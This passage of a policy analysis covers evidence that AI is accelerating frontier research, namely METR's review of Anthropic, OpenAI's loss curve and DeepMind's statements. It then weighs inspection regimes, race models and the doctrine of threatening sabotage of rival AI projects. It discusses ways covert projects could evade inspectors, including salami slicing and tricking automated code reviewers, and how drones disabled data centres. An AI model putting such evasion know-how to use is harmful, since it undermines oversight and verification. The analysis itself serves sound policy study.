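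A small lead grows by itself only if each generation of AI speeds up research by more than the next improvements get harder. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds in this way, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. A shortage of computing power for experiments could prevent this. Scher notes that nobody has publicly established how severe that shortage is, and that studies disagree.

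The leader must also keep its methods from its rivals and turn better models into military or economic power before those rivals catch up. Scher doubts that company security could withstand a well-resourced state. A rival that stole a model could catch up, and would also learn how far behind it had been.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

The best public evidence about AI-driven research comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, gave METR access to internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

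Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
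| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. AI was mostly helping human researchers and could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

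METR's staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined data on computing power, staffing, AI use and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. They did not try those models themselves, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. A rival trying to work out what a known data centre was for would want much the same information.

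Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before publication. The report discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. These bear directly on whether the acceleration will compound. Anthropic's reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". Evidence of how fast a developer is moving may therefore also help its rivals move faster, much as weapons inspections can expose a country's defences.

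Anthropic's public account was less alarming than its private one. In August the company published a risk report stating that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

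In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic then said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

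Anthropic cooperated with METR, and the difference between 1.97 and "less than 2" is small. But even after eleven weeks of access, the range was still 1.3 to 3, meaning that a year of work would produce between 1.3 and 3 years of progress at the old pace. A foreign government without such access would have to allow for a range at least as wide.

### OpenAI's loss curve and Google's steady trend

In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The record covers thirteen models since GPT-3.5 in 2022, tested on OpenAI's own code.

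*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026, written for METR with Tom Cunningham) fits two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of new training algorithms as early as 2027.

The curve does not show why loss fell faster. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. That would produce a sudden gain without any AI self-improvement, and the gain might not continue. The post presents this as the default explanation, not an established fact.

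Pretraining loss also doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Conversely, the loss data show a sharp break in 2026 that two broad capability measures do not. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

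Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only after they got better at understanding and monitoring their models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing the loss curve of Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He welcomed shared measures but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A company held to a limit on pretraining could put more effort into reinforcement learning, or use the time to find better training methods. Its models would keep improving, but a rival watching only the loss curve would think the company was holding back.

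Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had by contrast found no significant speed-up in its own progress, Decrypt reported in October 2026, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The laboratory attributed the above-trend score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment. However, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in its recent gains.

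Both statements can be true. If ideas are becoming harder to find, AI may have to contribute more and more just to keep progress at its old rate. The change may also have come after the period that the October report covered. But a rival government cannot tell from the statements alone which explanation is right. It also has reason to distrust the statements, because a company may want to impress investors with its speed and reassure regulators about its caution.

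### What a rival could infer from released models

Leading companies use models internally before releasing them, and they never release some models. By the time a rival can test a new model, the developer may have used it to build the next one.

This delay affects the apparent trend for Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone looking only at released models could argue that capability jumped once, with the Mythos models, and otherwise improved at its old pace. In his view, adding recent internal models makes that argument untenable. It also raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. Even with the new points, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump with Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fit the data well.

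Others think outsiders could see the acceleration all along, but not its cause. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist uses only public benchmark scores to find a break in Anthropic's trend in late 2025. OpenAI's progress had similarly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

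Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this reading some support. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four public measures by April and attributed it to reasoning models. METR instead attributes most of the current speed-up to AI, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons. The cause matters to a rival because a new training method gives its owner a one-time gain that others may copy, while research accelerated by AI could keep widening the lead.

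Outsiders can also use business data. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Revenue reflects how useful customers find the models, but it lags behind capability and also depends on prices and marketing.

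Outsiders can learn a lot from a single disclosure. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, but Kwa (2026) used this figure and standard economic models to calculate that AI coding tools alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The calculation assumes the new code was as concise and good as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with it. By Cotra's reasoning, doubling researchers' output would speed up overall progress by much less than a factor of two.

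All these signals exist because companies sell products and publish results. A secret government project would have no revenue and perhaps no public models. Its rivals would have to rely on spies and indirect signs, such as prominent researchers who stop publishing.

Everybody knows that the leading AI companies are investing, but rivals can't see how much the investment has achieved or how soon it might matter. Much of the uncertainty is therefore about E, the gain from arming, which the deterrer knows in Debs and Monteiro's model. That uncertainty could make a rival more willing to wait, as in *Peaceful Uncertainty*, unless it thinks the effects of a few months' delay could be irreversible.

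### Which research inspectors could detect

Governments might agree to restrict AI research and let inspectors check compliance. Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists 28 measures that could help, including audits, searches and rewards for whistleblowers. How well they would work depends on the activity being monitored.

| Activity | What it requires | How inspectors might detect it |
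|---|---|---|
| Testing an idea on a small model | Often fewer than eight chips | Whistleblowers, interviews or intelligence agencies |
| Testing the idea at larger scale | Many more chips | Monitoring of declared chips |
| Having AI systems do research | A capable model and relatively few chips | Software that reads the model's inputs and outputs |
| Improving the training data | New or better-selected data | Logs of the data, although the methods need more work |
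| Training a leading model with a new method | A very large cluster | Review of the training code |

The check in the last row is the most promising. A covert team might develop a better algorithm on a few hidden chips, but would want a large cluster to exploit it. If inspectors reviewed every large training run on declared chips for unfamiliar methods, the team could use the algorithm only at its own small site. Automated reviewers could report violations without showing human inspectors the rest of the code, which would reduce the risk to trade secrets. Inspectors would still need to verify that the review covered the right code and that nobody had tricked the reviewing system.

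Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies are probably the best way to find an undeclared project. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier research, few enough for governments to watch. One model for paying informants is the American securities regulator, which gives them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But these methods depend on people who know about the work. If AI systems take over most research, a secret project will need fewer people, and anyone with chips and a capable model can copy the AI researchers.

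Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem and is unsure how well countries could verify research restrictions. Most of the methods in the table also need a government's cooperation. Without an agreement, private research inside a known company is usually legal, and a foreign rival has no right to inspect it.

### When knowing a rival's progress adds to the danger

More openness could also change how developers behave. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) models a race in which developers can gain speed by neglecting safety. The danger in the model is an accident caused by the technology, which would harm everyone. The model does not include preventive attacks.

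Two developers have capabilities x₁ and x₂, drawn at random, and choose how much to invest in safety, s₁ and s₂. Safety work slows them down, so a developer's performance is x − s. The one with the higher performance is more likely to win, and a parameter m, called decisiveness, determines how much more likely. In a standard formula of this kind, developer 1 wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−m(a₁ − a₂))),

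where a₁ and a₂ are the two performances. If developer 1 leads by 0.1, its chance of winning is 52 per cent when m is 1 and 99 per cent when m is 50. In the second case, even a tiny gain in speed can be worth a large sacrifice of safety.

Emery and colleagues compare races in which developers know no one's capability, only their own, or their own and their rivals'. Learning a rival's capability can reduce the danger if the two developers are far apart, because the race is then less worth contesting. If they are close, each has more reason to cut corners on safety. In an earlier model, in which the slightest lead guarantees victory, Armstrong and colleagues found that it was more dangerous for developers to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own. Emery and colleagues show that this holds only when capability largely determines who wins. When luck matters more, knowing each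 other's capabilities is often safer.

The race for the first atomic bomb shows the danger of not knowing how much progress a rival has made. Edward Teller, a physicist on the American project, feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and urged a delay for more calculations. Emery and colleagues attribute the decision to proceed partly to American uncertainty about Germany's programme, which was in fact far behind.

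Whether AI races are decisive depends largely on self-improvement. If AI-driven research can turn a lead of a few months into a permanent one, the race resembles the version in which public information does harm. Openness is more likely to help if hardware limits and harder problems keep the leaders close together and luck decides much of the outcome.

The race model and Debs and Monteiro's model can also have opposite implications for whether to disclose the same evidence. Evidence that one country is far ahead may make a race safer, since the laggard has less to gain by cutting corners. But the laggard may also conclude that power is about to shift sharply against it, and consider attacking before its rival gains the full advantage.

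## Deterring a secret AI project by threatening sabotage

A government that feared a rival's secret AI project could sabotage it instead of going to war. It could interfere with a training run, cut a data centre's power lines or hide malicious code in the rival's model. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of such sabotage can stop any state from racing alone to superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A government might lose very little by sabotaging a project compared with invading a country, which makes the threat easier to believe. In Debs and Monteiro's model, however, a government that would lose less by attacking will also attack on weaker suspicion.

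### The model's terms applied to AI

| Term | Nuclear programme | AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Building a reactor or enrichment plant | Gathering hidden chips, or secretly moving known chips to automated research |
| Cost of arming (k) | Years of spending, and the risk of sanctions | Chips and staff, or mainly lost revenue if the developer already has both |
| Detection probability (p) | The chance of finding the plant in time | The chance of finding the chips, or of learning what they are computing, in time |
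| Gain from arming (E) | Safety from invasion and a stronger bargaining position | Possibly a decisive military and economic lead |
| Attack | An air strike or invasion | A cyberattack, physical sabotage or a missile strike |
| Cost of the attack (C) | Casualties, occupation and condemnation | Anything from a minor dispute to nuclear war |
| Effectiveness (N) | The time before the target can try again | The time needed to restore files, replace chips and resume work |

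Arming may be much cheaper for an AI developer than for a government that has to build a reactor, because a developer that already owns the chips can start a secret project by serving fewer customers. In the earlier example, arming cost 0.05 and brought a gain of 0.4, so peace required at least an 87.5 per cent chance of detection. If arming cost 0.005, peace would require at least a 98.75 per cent chance.

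The United States and China would each threaten the other with sabotage and face the same threat in return. A government planning to sabotage its rival's project would also have to protect its own.

### What sabotage would leave behind

AI developers can protect much of their work by storing copies of a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, at several sites. MIRI's essay *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that developers watch large training runs closely. If a saboteur spoiled a run, the developers could go back to a saved version and lose only the work since then.

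Malicious code can also destroy hardware, but it may leave most of the hardware undamaged. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. An AI project might use several kinds of chip at sites run by different companies, and engineers could switch off the power before an attack spread to all of them. MIRI also describes tabletop exercises in which players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides without stopping either.

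Chips are harder to replace than files. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the supply chain for the best AI hardware is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. A developer that had saved its model but lost most of its chips could run far fewer copies, which would slow any automated research.

The researchers would probably survive too, and they would remember which methods had worked. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear scientists as well as buildings in 2025. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's analysis for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), includes repeated assassinations of leading AI researchers among the actions China might take against an American project. But if AI systems came to do most of the research, every surviving copy of the weights would preserve some of the project's ability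 to do research.

In a close race, even a short delay may make an attack worthwhile. A developer that leads by three months and loses six to sabotage will be three months behind if its rival keeps working. The sabotaged developer then has the same reason to attack the new leader.

### When attacks become cheap

Reusing the numbers from the earlier example shows how much the cost of an attack can matter. The gain from arming is still 0.4, the cost of arming is 0.05 and the probability of detection is 50 per cent.

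| Deterrer's option | Cost of attack (C) | Target invests | Deterrer attacks | Share of attacks that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open war between great powers | 0.5 | 100% | 0% | – |
| The war in the earlier example | 0.2 | 67% | 83% | 30% |
| Covert sabotage that works as well as war | 0.05 | 22% | 78% | 75% |

The deterrer would lose 0.5 from an open war but only 0.4 from letting the target arm, so its threat of war is not credible and the target invests. Sabotage would lose it only 0.05, so sabotage is worthwhile once the deterrer believes there is at least a 12.5 per cent chance that the target is investing. The target knows this and usually does not invest, but the deterrer cannot see whether it has.

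Among 180 pairs of rivals in this position, 40 targets invest. The deterrer catches and attacks 20 of them. The other 160 targets, 140 of which have not invested, produce unclear signals, and the deterrer attacks three-quarters of them. It therefore makes 140 attacks in all, 105 of them on targets with no secret project.

These percentages illustrate the mechanism and do not forecast what the United States or China would do. They depend mostly on the assumption that carrying out sabotage would hurt the deterrer only an eighth as much as the loss it fears, but the victim might retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

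If sabotage has a 20 per cent chance of leading to open war, with its loss of 0.5, the average loss from an attack rises to 0.14. The deterrer then attacks 81 per cent of the time, 44 per cent of the attacks are mistaken, and about one case in six ends in open war. Open war never happened when it was the only option, but it becomes possible here because the average loss from sabotage is low enough for the deterrer to risk it.

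The illustration also assumes that sabotage always works. If it fails one time in ten, the deterrer has to attack more often to discourage investment, and the chance of an attack rises from 78 to 95 per cent. Three-quarters of the attacks are still mistaken. As in the earlier example, attacks that fail more than one time in eight cannot deter the target at all. Sabotage that only delays a project can also fail to deter. If the target still expects half of the original gain after an attack, it gains by investing, because the project costs 0.05 and has an expected return of 0.2.

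Finally, the model leaves out some ways sabotage differs from war. If sabotage fails, the deterrer can try again. The victim may also think its equipment broke down, in which case it cannot learn from the attack that secret projects provoke attacks.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They hold that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because each can spy on and disrupt the other's large AI projects, and neither would let the other gain sole control of a superintelligence. A state with that control could dominate its rivals, and if it lost control, the AI itself might threaten every country's survival.

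The basic model cannot represent a loss of control, because in it the deterrer loses exactly what the target gains. Suppose the target would still gain 0.4, but the deterrer expects to lose 0.8 because it fears an AI that nobody controls. Even an open war in which the deterrer lost 0.5 would then be a credible response. At a detection probability of 50 per cent, the deterrer would attack 85 per cent of the time, and a fifth of its attacks would be mistaken.

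Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating responses. States would begin with espionage, then covert sabotage, for example by degrading a training run. If that failed, they could turn to open cyberattacks, then physical strikes on data centres, and finally broader hostilities that threatened assets unrelated to AI. The rival could back down at each step. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state could not easily escape strikes by building underground, because frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat.

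Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is named after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power can strike first without suffering a devastating reply. But nuclear retaliation follows an attack, while MAIM requires a state to sabotage a rival's project before the rival has attacked anyone. Wildeford and Delaney object that nobody can be sure who carried out a cyberattack or whether a retaliatory strike would work. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor a known culprit, because a developer that expects its project to be sabotaged has less reason to start it, whoever the saboteur might be.

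Hendrycks and colleagues do not think the present situation is stable enough, and they propose several ways to improve it:

- Rivals should make clear which AI projects would provoke them and how their responses would escalate.
- Companies should build data centres in remote places, so that a strike would kill fewer people.
- States should adopt transparency measures, eventually including inspections with the help of AI, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only serves consumers.
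- States should avoid hardening their AI projects against sabotage in ways that look like preparation for a bid for dominance.

In the model, remote sites and a clear escalation ladder lower the cost of an attack, while transparency raises the probability of detection. If that probability reaches 87.5 per cent and an attack costs less than 0.4, the target stays unarmed and the deterrer never has to attack. If it stays at 50 per cent and the cost falls from 0.5 to 0.05, three in four attacks are mistaken, as the last row of the table shows. On this reasoning, inspections should detect secret projects reliably before anyone makes data centres easier to attack.

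### Knowing when to attack

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, makes an argument close to Debs and Monteiro's. American officials might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing to superintelligence, when it was preparing a national cloud computing service. They might also miss a new model design that put China far ahead. A government that feared permanent domination would have reason to attack before it could tell what its rival was doing.

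The mistaken attacks Arnold describes happen because officials misread ambiguous evidence, unlike those in the basic model. Both kinds could happen at once. Arnold also warns that a country might spread false information to make its AI projects look less advanced. Once rivals suspected this, honest evidence of slow progress would reassure them less.

Chips and data centres are the easiest things to monitor, but they may be poor guides to progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that needed much less money and infrastructure than its American competitors. Senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Arnold therefore wants intelligence agencies to also track algorithms, model designs and more efficient uses of data. This research can be done on a few chips, so it would still be hard to detect.

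The defenders' main answer is to watch for one dangerous activity, an "intelligence recursion". Hendrycks and Khoja define this as fully autonomous AI research and development, unlike today's AI-assisted research. They think a huge number of AI systems designing their own successors would clearly justify disruption.

This threshold is more precise than human-level AI, but a rival would still have trouble recognising it. Wildeford and Delaney, like MIRI, warn of "salami slicing", in which a developer advances in steps too small for any one of them to seem to justify an attack. For example, a company could let AI systems take over research one task at a time. METR could not measure Anthropic's speed-up precisely even with inside access, and a foreign intelligence service would have to judge from outside when humans had stopped making important contributions.

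Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not require a precise line. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. Delaney makes a similar point about Russian aircraft, which face an uncertain risk of being shot down when they fly near NATO countries. These examples show that vague threats can work. But a government knows when it has attacked a power grid, while a developer may not know whether its latest research tool looks to a rival like the start of a recursion.

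Rivals may also have no time to notice and respond if a secret project can produce superintelligence in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which they consider plenty of time. But the difference between months and years matters a great deal. If rivals have a 20 per cent chance each month of detecting a recursion, they have only a 49 per cent chance of detecting it within three months, and need more than nine months to reach the 87.5 per cent that secures peace in the example.

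Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that two powers watching each other for the critical moment could end up in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a state which finishes first may be able to prevent the attack meant to stop it. A developer near the end of a project therefore has reason to hurry, and its rivals have reason to strike early.

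Inspections could help, but MIRI argues that the plan to obtain them by threat is circular. The deterrer is supposed to threaten sabotage until its rival lets inspectors in. But it may need those inspectors to detect when the rival has crossed the line, and without that ability the threat is not effective. It could threaten other targets instead, but such blackmail carries a greater risk of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a more gradual process. States that can already spy on and sabotage each other would have reason to accept some transparency, which would then let them agree on clearer limits.

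MIRI prefers earlier limits that outsiders could monitor more easily, such as limits on making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres. These limits would give inspectors physical objects to count and leave more time to respond. They would also block some benefits of advanced AI, because the same chips have harmless uses.

Hendrycks and Khoja defend MAIM more broadly by arguing that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without it. They suggest that a country such as Russia might choose preventive war if it lost hope of stealing or sabotaging its rivals' best models. This defence is sound but limited. MAIM did not create the fear of falling behind, but a state can respond to the same uncertainty in different ways, and policies that make sabotage easier increase the number of cases in which it will attack on suspicion.

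### Whether the threat would work

Delaney breaks the case for MAIM into three claims and gives each a rough probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. In the example, the United States is in the lead and China is the potential attacker.

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence | 70% |
| China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
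| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these three probabilities gives 25 per cent, which Delaney presents as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. But Delaney defines the second claim to include such a delay, so the first two claims alone give a 42 per cent chance of it. The 25 per cent is better read as the chance that China delays American AI and the United States also gives way. All three probabilities are personal judgements.

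The analysis is more useful for identifying when the threat could work. Progress must be fast enough that a small lead could become decisive, yet slow enough for the other side to notice and act. China must also believe that it could not keep up by copying American advances. If it can steal an American model and run it on enough chips of its own, the United States gains less from arming and China has less reason to attack. A reply defending MAIM, posted beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article, counts the theft of model weights as a form of maiming because it narrows the gap. But theft would leave the American project intact and create a second copy of a possibly dangerous model.

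The United States would probably retaliate if China sabotaged American projects while speeding up its own, but it might accept a joint slowdown. Delaney thinks such a slowdown could last only with good verification, because each side would otherwise fear a secret breakout by the other. A verified slowdown would resemble the agreement in Plan A, with sabotage as the penalty for cheating.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap*, starting from the argument that the United States should race because superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. If that is true and rivals know it, they argue, a race invites attack unless the project stays secret or the rivals think they can win. They think secrecy is probably impossible at the scale required, and that a rival might risk a limited attack, hoping to contain the war that followed.

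Katzke and Futerman believe verification could work because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and be separate from the rest of the economy. That may have been a reasonable expectation for a huge government project, but it fits poorly with AI companies that use the same data centres for research and for paying customers.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

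Data centres have already proved vulnerable to attack. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three facilities of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. According to *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026), these are thought to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in any conflict. The strikes interrupted banking, payments and delivery apps across the region.

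An attacker can shut down a large cluster without hitting the halls that contain the chips, by disabling a few of the cooling units, transformers or generators, which often stand outside. In this case, fire suppression systems also caused water damage, on top of what the drones had done. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists reinforced buildings, underground sites and air defences as possible protection, but describes them as unlikely to reliably stop a sustained attack by swarms of cheap drones.

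In September, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones, while its Bahrain region was still offline (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). But most customers had resumed work elsewhere, using backups or data they could still copy. An AI developer with copies of its weights and access to other chips might recover in the same way, although it would need far more computing power than a bank or delivery company.

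Iran attacked Amazon's facilities to weaken or punish an enemy it was already fighting, not to prevent a shift in power caused by AI. It was responding to Operation Epic Fury, an American military campaign. Its Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military, and Iranian media gave the same reason for the attack on the Bahrain site. American forces use AWS, including for some intelligence work with Anthropic's Claude, but it is not known whether the strikes affected any military computing. Iran did not claim that Amazon was close to a dangerous new AI system, and the facilities were openly serving customers.

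The strikes are therefore good evidence that drones can disable data centres, but they do little to show that a state would start a war to stop a training run. They are also a poor guide to the consequences of an attack in peacetime, because Iran was already at war with the United States and so had much less to fear from escalation than China would.

The attacks did change one government's building plans. The UAE had intended to put a 5-gigawatt AI project, one of the largest outside the United States, on a single campus near Abu Dhabi. In September, six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the UAE was revising the plan because of the war (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) describes the new design as a network of smaller, hardened sites.

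MAIM's supporters want states to avoid hardening their AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja write that a rival that did so and refused to negotiate would confirm its hostile intentions. But the UAE has an obvious innocent reason to harden its data centres, since Iran has just bombed two in its territory. After the war, other governments can give the same reason whether or not they have something to hide, so hardening has become weaker evidence of a bid for dominance.

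If the UAE divided 5 gigawatts among fifty sites, each would still use 100 megawatts and be easy to find by satellite. But an attacker would have to hit many more targets and would find it harder to keep the attack limited.

### Protection instead of threats

Rehman and colleagues doubted that either the United States or China could disable hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Mazarr's alternative to MAIM would make such an attack harder still by having the United States disperse, conceal and defend its AI projects. The two countries would also formally promise not to attack each other's projects, and the United States would keep up with rivals' progress and prepare society for misuse and accidents. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise proposes to discourage conflict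 by making the AI industry more resilient.

In Debs and Monteiro's terms, resilience makes an attack less effective. If a project is resilient enough, the deterrer gains too little from an attack to make it worthwhile, so both mistaken and justified attacks stop. Nobody can then stop a project that really is dangerous. Concealment also lowers the probability of detection, so a state that hides its data centres for protection will look more like one that is racing in secret.

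Mazarr accepts this drawback because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields. In that case, no single project would bring a large, sudden gain in power, and a country could tolerate falling a little behind. If he is wrong, the promise not to attack would have the same commitment problem as the target's promise not to arm, because a government that believed its rival was months from permanent dominance would have a strong reason to break it.

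## How likely states are to attack over AI

No state has yet started a preventive war over AI, so nobody can estimate the risk from past cases. Researchers rely instead on formal models, comparisons with nuclear weapons and judgements about what leaders would believe, and their conclusions differ widely. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places Hendrycks and colleagues, who want states to deter superintelligence projects by threatening sabotage, among those who think preventive conflict most likely. It places Zachary Burdette and other researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, among those who think it least likely.

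### Conditions for an attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask what the political consequences would be if rapid progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) continued. They define AGI as AI that can match or exceed human performance on a broad range of tasks. A state might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI or to deny them to a rival. Burdette and Demelash assess that risk using four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in the AI newsletter *Import AI 430*.

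| Variable | An attack is more likely if leaders expect | Nearest term in Debs and Monteiro's model |
|---|---|---|
| The shift in power | A large, fast and lasting change | Gain from arming (E) |
| Effectiveness of preventive action | Force to stop the rival's project | Effectiveness (N), and the chance that an attack works |
| Cost of preventive action | No escalation to general war | Cost of preventive war (C) |
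| Inevitability of conflict | The rival to attack or make excessive demands once it is stronger | Also E, since it depends on how the rival would use its power |

In this framework, uncertainty about a rival's hidden progress matters because it affects how large and how near the shift in power appears. The probability of detection is not one of the four factors, so the framework could also apply to a project that everyone can see.

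Burdette and Demelash worked through three scenarios and concluded that war is unlikely in absolute terms. They think an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if those leaders also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for the first mover. A low estimate makes sense when an attack requires several conditions at once. If each of the four variables had an even chance of favouring an attack, independently of the others, all four would do so only 6 per cent of the time. In practice the variables are probably related, because a leader who fears permanent domination will also accept worse consequences from attacking.

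The low estimate is for war, and smaller attacks may be more likely. A later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, refers to preventive attacks and military action where the first version referred to preventive wars. The distinction between war and smaller attacks helps reconcile the study with Delaney's estimates, which implied a 42 per cent chance of effective Chinese attacks on a leading American project but counted sabotage as well as war.

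### Protecting a monopoly

Burdette and Demelash also judge that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. In the first case, the attacker already has AGI and wants to keep others from getting it. In the second, the attacker is behind and wants to stop the leader.

Their variables suggest some reasons for this. A state that has AGI has seen what it can do, while a state without it must act on a forecast. AGI might also make an attack more effective, for example by finding weaknesses in the rival's computer networks. And a trailing state may be able to steal or copy the leader's work instead of fighting.

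A rough calculation shows how much these differences could matter. Suppose each government thinks there is an even chance that its rival will soon have AGI. The state that is behind thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that AGI would be decisive and a 50 per cent chance that an attack would stop the project, so its attack has a 7.5 per cent chance of preventing a decisive loss. The monopolist is 90 per cent sure that AGI is decisive and 80 per cent sure that its attack would work, so its attack has a 36 per cent chance. If both feared the same loss, the monopolist would accept almost five times as much harm from attacking. But the state that is behind may have more to lose, since it faces domination, while the monopolist faces only the return of an equal rival.

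A state that alone has AGI is in much the same position as the deterrer in Debs and Monteiro's game. It knows what the capability is worth but has to guess whether its rival is secretly acquiring it. A state without AGI may be equally unsure of the leader's progress, but it is also unsure what AGI would do. The danger of a mistaken preventive war may therefore be greatest after one state has AGI and suspects others of catching up.

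American strategists have nevertheless discussed attacking to prevent a monopoly. In 2026 Jacob Stokes, a former White House official now at CNAS, urged the US government to consider extreme measures, including strikes on Chinese data centres, if China seemed about to reach AGI first.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

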